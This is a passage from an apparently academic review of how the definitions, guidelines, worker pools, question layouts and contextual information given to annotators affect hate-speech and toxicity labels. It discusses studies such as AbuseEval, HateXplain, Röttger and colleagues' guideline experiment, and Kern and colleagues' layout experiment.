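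The people, the date and the definition all changed between OLID and AbuseEval, so we can't attribute the drop to 62% to the definition alone. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem, who now publishes as Talat, found that amateur annotators from a crowd platform were more likely than experts to label tweets as hate speech. Replacing crowd workers with researchers might therefore have shrunk OLID's offensive category even under the old definition. Rechecking only the posts labelled offensive would also have removed some of them under any wording, because it could remove false positives but not add posts the first workers had missed.

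Other evidence does suggest that the new labels capture something different. Caselli and colleagues built a classifier that flags any post containing one of 861 strongly offensive words. On OLID's labels, its F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.72, against 0.83 for the best system in a public contest. On the AbuseEval labels, it scored 0.66. The two tests are not strictly comparable because abusive posts are rarer than offensive ones, but we would expect a lower score if fewer of the new labels depend on profanity.

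They also trained the same language model on each set of labels and tested it on HatEval, a separate collection of tweets about immigrants and women. The average F1 was 0.59 with the AbuseEval labels and 0.53 with OLID's. The gain came from fewer false alarms. The model trained on AbuseEval found 51% of the hateful tweets, while the one trained on OLID found 71%. F1 for hate speech alone was also lower with AbuseEval, falling from about 0.56 to 0.52. The narrower AbuseEval labels would suit a requester who cares more about not flagging harmless posts than about catching as much hate speech as possible.

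### The same wording with new workers

One way to judge how much a change of workers matters is to have new workers label texts under the same definition. Korre (2025) did this in *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, as part of a larger relabelling project. On Appen's platform, crowd workers in the United States labelled texts from three existing datasets under five definitions: toxic (Jigsaw's wording), offensive (OLID's), hateful (Davidson and colleagues'), abusive, and a catch-all that covered all four. Korre changed only the term and its definition between versions of the instructions and kept the examples the same.

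Agreement was generally low and varied between batches. It varied least for toxicity and the catch-all definition, but alpha was below 0.5 for both. These broad definitions may have had an advantage, because alpha tends to be higher for labels that apply to about half of the items, and half of the texts in each batch were harmful according to the original labels.

Korre then trained classifiers on the old labels and tested them against both old and new ones. The first row below is for a classifier trained on the hate speech labels of Davidson and colleagues, and the second is for one trained on Jigsaw's toxicity labels. Korre tested each classifier on new texts from its own source.

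| Trained on | Original labels | New "hateful" labels | New "toxic" labels | New "offensive" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech labels | 82% | 64% | 75% | 64% |
| Toxicity labels | about 74% | 59–61% | 83–85% | 62–68% |

In the second row, the higher figure in each range is for the toxicity classifier and the lower is for the hate speech classifier, both on the same Wikipedia comments. Because each source contributed at most 250 texts, chance could move any of these figures by five or six percentage points.

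The first row is more surprising because the classifier's accuracy fell by 18 points when Korre switched from the old "hateful" labels to the new ones, even though both rest on the same definition. It fell just as far on the "offensive" labels, and by only 7 points on the "toxic" ones. Using the same definition therefore did not produce the same labels. The workers, the year, the examples and the answer options had all changed. Davidson and colleagues had offered "offensive" as an alternative to "hate speech". In the second row, by contrast, both classifiers did best on the labels that new workers gave under Jigsaw's original definition.

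### One group of workers, three concepts

When the same people label several concepts at once, differences between the labels can't be due to a change of workers or dates. Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, report such labels for 3,481 comments on political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive and toxic, and the majority decided each label. The definition of "hateful" came from Davidson and colleagues, and that of "toxic" from Jigsaw. A comment was offensive if it contained "hurtful, derogatory, or obscene" remarks.

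Workers gave none of the three labels to 2,381 comments and at least one to 1,100, but all three to only 263.

| Comments labelled | Also hateful | Also offensive | Also toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful (404) | – | 76% | 75% |
| Offensive (862) | 36% | – | 72% |
| Toxic (803) | 38% | 77% | – |

*How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations* criticizes researchers for often treating concepts such as hate speech, offensiveness and toxicity as interchangeable. On these figures, that is a serious mistake for hate speech, since nearly two-thirds of the comments labelled offensive were not labelled hateful. It is a smaller mistake for offensiveness and toxicity, whose labels matched on 88% of all comments, including those with neither label. Some of the remaining differences must be noise, because the panels were so small.

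Workers did not follow the definitions closely. They labelled 97 comments as hateful but not offensive, almost a quarter of all the hateful ones. Yet a comment that expresses hatred of a group, or aims to demean its members, is presumably also hurtful or derogatory. Workers may have reserved "offensive" for crude language, as many people do in everyday speech, or seeing three labels together may have encouraged them to look for differences.

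Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues used 823 of the comments to examine which features predicted each label. Threats and sarcasm both raised the odds of a "toxic" label (odds ratios of 1.41 and 1.19), although Jigsaw's definition mentions neither. They also report that comments directed at a group or individual were more likely to be labelled hateful, as the definition of "hateful" would suggest. But this result was significant only at the 10% level, the category combines groups with individuals, and the same feature predicted "toxic" labels more strongly.

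The largest odds ratios, from 4.7 to 7.3, were for how often the five workers on a comment used the label in general. These ratios compare a panel that never uses a label with one that always does, so they exaggerate the difference between ordinary panels. They are still consistent with the evidence from Korre's relabelling that a definition leaves a good deal to the annotator's judgement.

All these workers had passed a test in which they had to give three comments the same labels as three existing classifiers did. The test may have favoured people who already separated the concepts as those classifiers did, so an unscreened group might show a different overlap.

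### Labels based on three countries' laws

For another part of the thesis, Korre asked three people with legal training to decide whether each of 100 HatEval tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hateful was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and British laws, taken separately. One was a doctoral candidate in criminal law, one was a master's student in criminology, and one held a master's degree in European law. They read the laws in English, and the work took each person about ten hours.

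| Law | All three say prosecutable | Two | One | None | Average kappa between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

By the experts' majority vote, 20 tweets would be prosecutable in Greece, 25 in Italy and 19 in the United Kingdom. If these experts are right, most of the tweets the crowd called hateful would be legal in all three countries. Again, both the definition and the people judging changed between the crowd's labels and the experts'. Comparing the three laws isolates the effect of the definition better, because the same experts judged the same tweets under each law.

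Individual tweets were labelled differently in ways the totals don't show. Korre observes that the Italian law leaves out gender, so it doesn't cover some abuse of women that might be punishable in Greece or the United Kingdom. Many tweets about immigrants were prosecutable only under British law. In both cases the laws differ in their choice of target groups, the first item on Khurana and colleagues' list.

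The experts also applied some laws more consistently than others. They gave 76 "prosecutable" verdicts out of a possible 300 under the Greek law and the same number under the Italian law, but they agreed far less under the Greek law. The label's frequency therefore can't explain the gap in kappa. With only three experts and 100 tweets, the gap may partly reflect one expert's reading of the Greek law, but it suggests that a definition can change how much people agree without changing how often they use the label.

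Much of the experts' disagreement was about whether a tweet could incite violence, which they usually had to judge without knowing who wrote it or what it answered. Two experts saw no clear racial motive in "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". The third considered the political climate and the wall on the US-Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. The guideline could have settled that case by specifying whether to consider current events.

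### Where one definition leaves workers divided

Disagreement among workers using the same definition can show which of its choices are unclear. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hateful, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the individual labels and found that workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Workers also disagreed on 950 test posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between hateful and offensive.

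Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between hateful and offensive. The figures support a more modest claim, because at least one worker chose "normal" for each of the other 545 disputed posts, so most disputes were about whether a post was harmful at all. Their significance test does not address the 42.6% either. It shows that posts with the majority label "offensive" were disputed more often (68%) than hateful (51%) or normal ones (36%), which is unsurprising for a category that lies between the other two.

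Even so, the choice of labels matters. If the requester had combined "hateful" and "offensive" into one label, the 405 disputes between them would have disappeared, and the share of disputed test posts would have fallen from about 50% to 29%. But the dataset would no longer distinguish hate speech from insults.

Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the 405 disputes. Workers highlighted the words that led them to their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two workers' highlights by dividing the number of words both marked by the number either marked. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed on the label. This suggests they noticed the same insult but differed over how serious it was, although a hasty reader would also highlight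 an obvious slur. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three workers per post, a lone dissenter may have made a mistake.

Training on the split labels instead of the majority label did not help here, although it had in the Wikipedia job. Accuracy on disputed posts was 58% either way, compared with 80% on posts where the workers had agreed. These tests used the majority label as the right answer, so a classifier that predicted the dissenter's label on a disputed post was marked wrong.

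The overview by Khurana and colleagues suggests why workers found it hard to tell hateful posts from offensive ones. HateXplain's definition names the groups it covers, but it doesn't specify what kind of reference to a group, or what possible consequence, makes a post hateful. A worker who saw a slur in a joke had to decide without such criteria whether it was hateful or merely offensive.

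## Experiments that vary the definition or the guideline

When researchers relabel an old dataset under a new definition, they usually change the workers as well, so it is hard to tell which change altered the labels. In a randomised experiment, researchers avoid this problem by recruiting workers from one pool, randomly assigning them different instructions and having them all label the same posts. If the groups' labels differ by more than chance would produce, the instructions are the likely cause.

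In one experiment, a definition did not reliably increase agreement. In another, workers with a detailed guideline reached a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.15 for workers with a short definition.

### A platform's rule as the definition

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, studied German tweets about the refugee crisis. They first labelled several hundred themselves, with two of six annotators judging each tweet. Their alpha was only 0.38, although they all knew the published definitions of hate speech. Their example of a difficult case is "the refugees will live off our money", which is a generalisation and perhaps unfair, but it is unclear from the definitions whether it is hate speech.

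They then asked 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets. Twenty-five of them, chosen at random, saw Twitter's policy on hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. The policy prohibited promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as race, religion or gender. Participants decided whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, then rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6.

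| | With the definition | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Should be banned | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

The definition may have made people a little less willing to call a tweet hate speech, but the experiment was too small to show it. If the p-value comes from an ordinary comparison of averages, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 6.

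Agreement was poor with or without the definition. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, far below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite the experiment as showing that people's alignment with the definition resulted in very low reliability. Reliability was also very low among the people who saw no definition, so the experiment can't show that aligning with the definition was the cause.

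The definition hardly changed how the two groups ranked the 20 tweets from least to most hateful. The share of people who chose "hate speech" for each tweet in one group correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. With 25 and 31 labels per tweet and alphas in the reported range, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that two groups with identical views would produce a correlation of about 0.86 to 0.92, so 0.895 is about as high as could be expected. The definition could still have changed how many tweets people called hate speech, because a correlation ignores differences in overall level.

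### Changed opinions or repeated answers

The definition had a clear effect only on answers about banning. Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their own opinion with the definition, because those who saw it gave different answers to the first two questions, on hate speech and banning, in only 18 of 500 cases. The overall rates for the two questions were equal, so in nine of these cases a participant must have seen hate speech but opposed a ban, and in the other nine a participant must have supported a ban without seeing hate speech.

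People without the definition treated whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned as quite separate questions. They answered each question 620 times, judging a tweet to be hate speech about 250 times and favoring a ban 109 times. So in at least 141 of the cases where they saw hate speech, more than half, they would have left the tweet online.

But the definition was Twitter's rule about what users may not do. A person who has just decided that a tweet breaks Twitter's rule has more or less decided that Twitter should ban it. Annotators may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, or taken the second question to be about the same rule, without changing their mind about what people should be free to post. The offensiveness ratings were almost the same in both groups, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone can come to favour a ban without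 finding the tweet more offensive.

Repetition is the simpler explanation, but the design can't rule out a change of opinion. Asking the same people about similar tweets a week later, without showing them the rule, would have helped distinguish the two, because a changed opinion should last longer than a repeated answer.

### Three sets of instructions for the same tweets

Röttger and colleagues tested a short definition and a full guideline in one experiment. They randomly assigned 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets, in the same order, as hateful or not.

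The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with instructions to judge objectively and a link to detailed criteria. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition, under which a post was hate speech if it was abusive and targeted either a protected group, such as women, or people for belonging to one.

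| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Chance agreement (calculated) | Share of the rarer label (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 | 67% | 20% |
| Full guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 | 71% | 17% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 68% | 20% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Rearranging the kappa formula gives

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

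For the first group, this is (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.67. With two labels, Fleiss' chance agreement is also p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of the rarer label. Solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(2 × chance agreement − 1)) / 2

which is about 0.20 for the first group.

The rise in kappa comes from workers agreeing more on individual tweets, rather than from the guideline leading them to split the tweets more evenly between the two labels. The calculated shares are similar in all three groups, and the guideline group's share is slightly further from an even split, which makes a high kappa harder to reach.

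The calculation can't show whether "hateful" made up about 20% or about 80% of the new labels. Both shares are far from the original split. The 200 tweets came from the dataset by Davidson and colleagues, whose workers had called half of them hateful by majority vote. Röttger and colleagues have published the individual labels, so anyone can count them.

Twenty workers form 190 pairs for each tweet. The first group disagreed about as much as it would have if every tweet had produced a 17-to-3 split. The group given the guideline disagreed less than it would have with one dissenter on every tweet.

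### Why the third group matters

The second group had detailed criteria, but it was also asked about criteria instead of personal feelings, so comparing it with the first group alone would not show which change was responsible for the improvement. The third group was asked the same question as the second and given a one-sentence definition, and it did no better than the first. The detailed guideline therefore probably caused the improvement.

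The third group's prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, lacks the request for objective judgements and the advice to disregard personal feelings. If the workers saw this version, the second and third groups differed in two ways. The missing sentence probably explains little of such a large gap, though, because being told to be objective doesn't help a worker decide what counts as abusive.

Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, argues that the workers with the short definition were probably applying their own views rather than being careless, because they disagreed about much the same tweets as the group asked for its own judgement. If either group had answered at random, its disagreements would have fallen on different tweets. This argument is persuasive for the groups as a whole, but a few workers in each could still have been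 careless without changing the pattern much.

Collecting more labels may make up for the lower reliability of a short definition, but it doesn't replace a guideline when the requester wants a particular rule applied. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one label, the Spearman-Brown formula suggests that the average of about 20 labels from the short-definition group would be as reliable as one label from the guideline group. However, the average would estimate what share of people consider the tweet hateful, while the guideline label would record one worker's application of the requester's rule.

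### How far one guideline's success extends

The experiment tested one guideline on one set of tweets. Davidson and colleagues had found their tweets by searching for hate terms, so the labels for many of them probably depend on the same few words. A guideline with a clear rule about those words could determine the labels for dozens of tweets, but it might help much less with sarcasm or coded insults, where workers must first figure out what the writer means.

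To encourage disagreement, Röttger and colleagues chose tweets that had split the original workers two to one, which means that only one in three pairs of those workers agreed. In the new group that gave its own judgement, 74% of pairs agreed. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have been due to chance, since three labels are too few to show that a tweet is divisive. The original workers also had a third option, "offensive", which would have produced some splits that a yes-or-no question can't.

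The experiment doesn't show which parts of the guideline worked. It might have been the list of protected groups, the rules for hard cases or the examples, so a different guideline of the same length might not produce a kappa near 0.78. Even professional moderators, who usually have rules to follow, can disagree a great deal. Sang and Stanton cite a study in which the kappa for comments labelled by two moderators was 0.46.

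High agreement also doesn't show that the guideline is right. Suppose a requester tells workers to label a post hateful if and only if it contains one of 50 listed slurs. Agreement would be close to perfect, but the workers would miss the tweet mentioned earlier that denied that anyone except Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive, because it contains no slur. They would also flag posts that quote a slur to object to it. Two requesters could write opposite rules about quoted slurs and both get a kappa of 0.78.

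A requester can check whether workers have understood a guideline by comparing their labels with those of the people who wrote it. The paper reports no such comparison, so the 20 workers could in principle have shared a misreading. Whether the guideline itself is good depends on whose view of hate speech the requester wants to enforce. Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in making it.

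Even so, ordinary Mechanical Turk workers applied a detailed guideline consistently here, without any reported training. This result challenges a common assumption, found in *Web(er) of Hate*, that prescriptive guidelines go with small, curated groups of annotators and descriptive work with larger, more diverse crowds.

Most requesters have not tried guidelines this detailed. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse. They describe the guidelines as very detailed for only two, and call OLID's very brief. Both projects with very detailed guidelines also had experts, or a group led by experts, settle disagreements. The 11 datasets are a selection and may not be typical, but the instructions for several of the best known are closer to what the experiment's third group received than to what its second group did.

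### What workers do when instructions run out

Interviews with workers help explain why the short definition had so little effect. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers in the United States about labelling hate speech against women. The workers shared their screens and explained their decisions as they labelled tweets.

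Most workers put the instructions ahead of their own views, largely because requesters can refuse to pay for work they don't like. One worker kept a notebook for long guidelines, and another went back to the criteria when unsure. A third followed the definition if there was one, but if the task was only to "annotate hate speech", would ask, "what do I think of hate speech as?" But one worker sometimes put personal values first and got into trouble for it, and another, who had years of good standing on the platform, felt free to take a more personal view.

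When the instructions didn't settle a case, several workers turned to ideas about free speech. One thought people should be able to say almost anything "as long as it's not threatening", but also admitted that their answers could change with their mood that day. Another pointed out that hate speech laws are different in the United States, and had learned from earlier jobs to expect true hate speech to include a call to violence. Other workers set a lower threshold for hate speech. One preferred to err on the side of caution and apply the label to any tweet that would make somebody uncomfortable.

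Suppose two of these workers use the short definition from the experiment to judge an invented tweet, "Women can't handle responsibility." Its target is clearly a protected group, so the label depends on whether the tweet is abusive. The free-speech supporter sees no threat and marks it as not hateful. The cautious worker thinks it would upset people and marks it as hateful. Both have followed the definition. They would both mark the tweet as hateful if the guideline counted claims of inferiority as abuse.

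Sang and Stanton's account of meaning supports this explanation. They use an earlier distinction between meaning that readers find by recognising a pattern in the text, such as a marker of sarcasm, and meaning that depends on ideas they already hold. Readers who understand every word of a tweet can still disagree about the second kind. The workers' remarks about law and free speech express ideas they already held.

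These interviews may help explain the experiment by Ross and colleagues, where participants given no definition called 40% of tweets hate speech but wanted only 18% banned. A worker who reads "Is this hate speech?" as "Should someone remove this?" will use the label much less often than one who takes the question literally. A short definition prevents that reading only if it also explains what the requester will do with the label.

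Nine interviews can show how workers reason, but not how common each kind of reasoning is. All nine workers lived in the United States, and workers in Britain or Germany might appeal to different laws. The researchers were also paying the interviewees, who may therefore have stressed how carefully they follow instructions.

### More detail without more agreement

The same paper includes a labelling study in which more detailed categories hardly helped. Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 workers label 15 tweets as hate speech or not, and then label 15 different tweets using six options. These were four specific kinds of hate speech against women, such as threats and sexualised abuse, plus "other hate speech" and "not hate speech". The instructions described each category and gave two examples. The researchers had already labelled all 140 tweets in the pool, 50 of them as hateful, with a legal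 expert deciding disputed cases.

The table below comes from the paper's counts of labels, with the five kinds of hate speech combined.

| | Two options | Six options |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hateful when experts said hateful | 50% | 75% |
| Labelled hateful when experts said not hateful | 28% | 50% |
| Labels that matched the experts' | 64% | 59% |
| Krippendorff's alpha (hateful or not) | 0.149 | 0.161 |

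Hettiachchi and colleagues emphasise the first row, which shows that workers found more of the hateful tweets in the second phase. But workers also flagged far more of the harmless ones, and their overall accuracy fell. The new categories mainly led them to use a hate speech label more often.

The comparison was not randomised. Everyone did the two phases in the same order and saw different tweets in each, so practice, tiredness and the tweets themselves could have affected the results. The number of answer options also changed, so someone clicking at random would choose a hate speech option half the time in the first phase and five times out of six in the second.

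The wording of one category may also have undermined the rest of the guideline. Workers were to choose "other hate speech" for content that they thought should count as hate speech but that fitted none of the specific types, which left the decision to their own judgement. The experts placed 20 of the 50 hateful tweets in this category. A long guideline with such a category can leave as much to workers' judgement as a short definition does.

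In the first phase, left-leaning workers labelled 29% of tweets hateful and right-leaning workers labelled 42%. In the second, the figures were 45% and 68%. The political gap grew, whereas it should have shrunk if the extra detail had replaced personal judgement with a shared rule. The difference between men and women shrank and was no longer statistically significant in the second phase.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also measured workers' "moral integrity", meaning how much they value acting on their principles. Workers who scored higher matched the experts less often, with a correlation of −0.55 in the second phase. The researchers suggest that workers must suppress their own values to follow instructions, and that people with strong principles find this harder. A simpler possible explanation is that these workers also used the hate speech labels more (correlation 0.61). The experts considered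 most of the tweets harmless, so anyone who flags more tweets will tend to disagree with them more often. The correlation doesn't show whether principle, carelessness or something else made these workers flag more.

### Telling workers about the author's dialect or race

Instructions can also add information about a post. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested this as a way to reduce bias against African American English. In one example of this bias, they report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless sentence in that dialect, a score of 95%.

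They found a similar pattern in a classifier trained on the labels of Davidson and colleagues. Among tweets that the dataset's workers had considered harmless, the classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English more typical of white users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that later research found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

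For their experiment, Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from two existing datasets, with a mix of dialects and earlier labels. Mechanical Turk workers decided whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". Five workers judged each tweet under each of three sets of instructions:

- The control group saw only the tweet.
- The dialect group also saw the dialect that a computer model had inferred from the tweet's words, with a note that dialect is strongly associated with a speaker's race or ethnicity.
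- The race group instead saw the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect.

Both sets of additional instructions explained that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The results below are for tweets in African American English.

| Instructions | Workers | "Yes", could offend anyone | "Yes", offensive to me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
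| Dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Information about race lowered the share of definite "yes" answers by 12 percentage points on the first question and 9 on the second. Information about dialect had a clear effect only on the first. On the question about offending anyone, the drop in "yes" answers was matched mostly by a rise in "no" answers rather than "maybe".

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* takes this as evidence that part of the problem comes from the annotation rather than the text. That seems right, because every group labelled the same tweets. The size of the effect is less certain. The paper says that different workers labelled each version but doesn't mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Each worker also judged dozens of tweets on average. If the significance tests treated every label as independent,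 they overstate how certain the result is.

### The bias that remained

Workers who knew the author's likely race still thought 30% of the tweets in African American English could definitely offend someone. Bias doesn't explain all of these ratings, since the researchers deliberately included tweets with toxic labels, and some of those must have been offensive in any dialect.

The paper doesn't report results for tweets in white-aligned English, so we can't tell how much bias remained. Suppose "yes" answers for those tweets fell from 30% to 18% under the race instructions. Workers would then have become more lenient towards everyone, and the gap between the dialects would still be about 12 points. If the figure had stayed at 30%, the gap would have disappeared.

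The workers may also have changed their answers without changing their opinions. About three-quarters of them were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have affected the responses. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) raises the opposite concern, that drawing attention to race can strengthen workers' biases. If the instructions made most workers more lenient and a few harsher, the averages in the table would show only the net fall.

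Whether such instructions are appropriate depends on the question. Knowing the dialect helps workers judge what a tweet means or how other people would take it. But "Is this offensive to you?" is about the worker's own reaction, and telling workers beforehand that certain words are harmless may influence the opinion the requester is trying to record. This isn't a problem in a prescriptive job, because the requester can state in the rule how to treat dialect.

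The information shown to workers also has to be right. The model inferred dialect from vocabulary, and many African Americans don't use African American English in every situation or at all. Workers could mark a prediction as wrong, which helps somewhat, but they had only the same short text to judge it by.

### How examples can steer labels

The race instructions also included a table of examples, each with the author's race and the correct answers. Both examples by Black authors were marked as not toxic. One was a joke about losing a basketball game and the other a complaint about repeated phone calls. Several examples by white authors were marked as toxic, including "You are a MORON."

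Each of these answers is reasonable by itself, but together they could teach workers to label any tweet by a Black author as harmless. Workers who did this would produce the fall shown in the table without learning anything about dialect, and would also mislabel real insults by Black authors. The experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the information about race, because workers in this group received both. A cleaner design would include a Black author's insult and a white author's harmless slang among the examples, or give some workers the information without any examples.

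Examples can also narrow a definition. If a guideline defines threats broadly but illustrates them only with death threats, workers may overlook "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop." This is especially likely when workers scan for familiar words, as some did in interviews by Hettiachchi and colleagues. One looked for "specific words" and went back to the instructions to check which racial slurs they mentioned. The same workers valued examples, and one called them "always helpful", so leaving them out is not a good solution.

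Pairs of similar posts with different labels make it harder for workers to learn shortcuts such as looking for a particular word. A guideline on slurs could include one post that uses a slur to attack someone and another that quotes the same slur to report abuse. Both posts contain the slur, so workers have to apply the rule to tell them apart. The requester should use different posts as gold items, because workers who had only memorised the guideline's examples would pass a test that reused them.

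## Experiments that vary question order, answer format and context

Besides writing the guideline, requesters must decide whether to ask workers one question or two, in which order, with two answer options or five, and with or without the rest of the conversation. Experiments have found that such choices can change labels by several percentage points even when the definition stays the same. Researchers who study disagreement often leave these choices out. *Who and What?*, for example, does not account for the annotation set-up or the order of items in its analysis of why annotators' labels differ.

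### Five layouts with the same definitions

For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 Prolific workers in the United States to five versions of one task, which differed only in how the screens divided and ordered its two questions. Everyone read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time. The 3,000 tweets came from the dataset by Davidson and colleagues and included clear and disputed cases. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets, and three workers labelled each tweet in each version.

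| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, with both labels to tick | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two passes: hate speech for every tweet, then offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two passes: offensive for every tweet, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

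Workers used both labels least often when the two questions shared a screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

A researcher using a sample of 3,000 tweets to estimate how common offensive tweets are would normally report a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, but the choice of layout moved the estimate by up to 7.4 percentage points. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, re-analysed these labels to compare them with labels from language models. They calculated that, once layout is included, the variance of the estimated rates is 13 to 15 times what sampling alone would produce.

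### Why one screen produced fewer labels

Kern and colleagues offer several explanations but say that their data cannot distinguish between them. One is least-effort answering, which survey researchers call satisficing. A worker on the single screen could tick one box and move on even if both labels applied, whereas on separate screens answering "yes" took no more effort than answering "no".

Another explanation is that seeing the two labels together makes people focus on the difference between them. The hate speech rates fit this quite well. They were lowest when both questions were on one screen (27%), higher when one followed the other (28–30%), and highest when workers answered them in separate passes (32–34%).

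The order of the buttons may also have mattered, since the hate speech button always came first. Kern and colleagues regret not testing the reverse order. If workers tended to click the first button, though, the single screen should have produced more hate speech labels than the other layouts, but it produced the fewest.

The tutorial's definition of offensive language could also have lowered the offensive rate on the single screen. The tutorial defined it as highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but then gave an example of a tweet that was both. A worker who saw both boxes and remembered the definition might tick only "hate speech" for a racist tweet, but would probably say yes if asked separately whether the tweet was offensive. This wouldn't explain why the hate speech rate fell too.

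The two-pass layouts provide some evidence of fatigue. Workers called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came in the first pass, but 54.4% when it came in the second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. When the questions alternated tweet by tweet, the share called offensive was almost the same in either order. The order of the questions therefore seems to matter less than whether workers have already gone through the tweets once.

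A later experiment supports this. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that workers became slightly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as a task went on. Tiredness may explain this, but workers may also have learned to apply a stricter standard for what counts as offensive. In the second pass, insults may also have affected them less because they had already read every tweet once.

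The effect of order on hate speech labels is less certain when the questions alternate. The gap is only 1.4 points (29.6% against 28.2%), but Kern and colleagues report a t-value of 5.93, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That value looks too high, though the gap may be real. A simple test that treats every label as independent gives a t-value of about 2.1. Accounting for both groups having seen the same tweets would probably raise this a little, while accounting for each worker having supplied dozens of labels should lower it.

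### How much disagreement came from changing the workers

Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels that each tweet received in the different layouts. Alpha between pairs of layouts ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. The apparently large effect of layout may be overstated, because every comparison also involved different workers and a majority of three labels is unstable.

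If a quarter of the tweets split the whole workforce 70 to 30 and the rest split it 90 to 10, two panels of three workers using the same layout would reach different majorities on about 12.5% of tweets (34% of the more divisive ones and 5% of the others). The highest alpha for offensive language, 0.74, also corresponds to different labels on about 12.5% of tweets, if majorities called tweets offensive about as often as individual workers did. Ordinary disagreement between workers could therefore produce an alpha of 0.74 even if layout had no effect.

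By the same conversion, the majority labels from the single-screen layout differed from those in the other four layouts on about 17.5% of tweets on average, while those four differed from one another on about 13.5%. The single screen may therefore have added about four points of disagreement, with most of the rest coming from the change of workers.

For hate speech, layout explains even less of the disagreement. Alpha was 0.54 between the two versions that differed only in which question came first for each tweet. It was higher, at 0.60, between the single-screen version and the two-screen version with hate speech first, although these differed more in design.

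Kern and colleagues have published the individual labels, so anyone can test this more directly. If two workers using the same layout agree no more often than two workers using different layouts, layout is not an important source of disagreement about individual tweets. Layout could still change the overall rates, because small shifts in the same direction on many tweets add up.

### Effects on classifiers

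To test whether layout affected classifiers, Kern and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and averaged the results of ten runs. Their main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on tweets labeled positive and its accuracy on tweets labeled negative.

On test labels from all five layouts combined, balanced accuracy for offensive language ranged from 0.772 for classifiers trained on single-screen labels to 0.802 for those trained on labels from the two-screen version with the offensive question first. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.681 to 0.704. Classifiers did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from other layouts. This suggests that the layouts did not lead workers to apply clearly different ideas of hate speech, because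 classifiers would then probably have done best on labels from their own layout.

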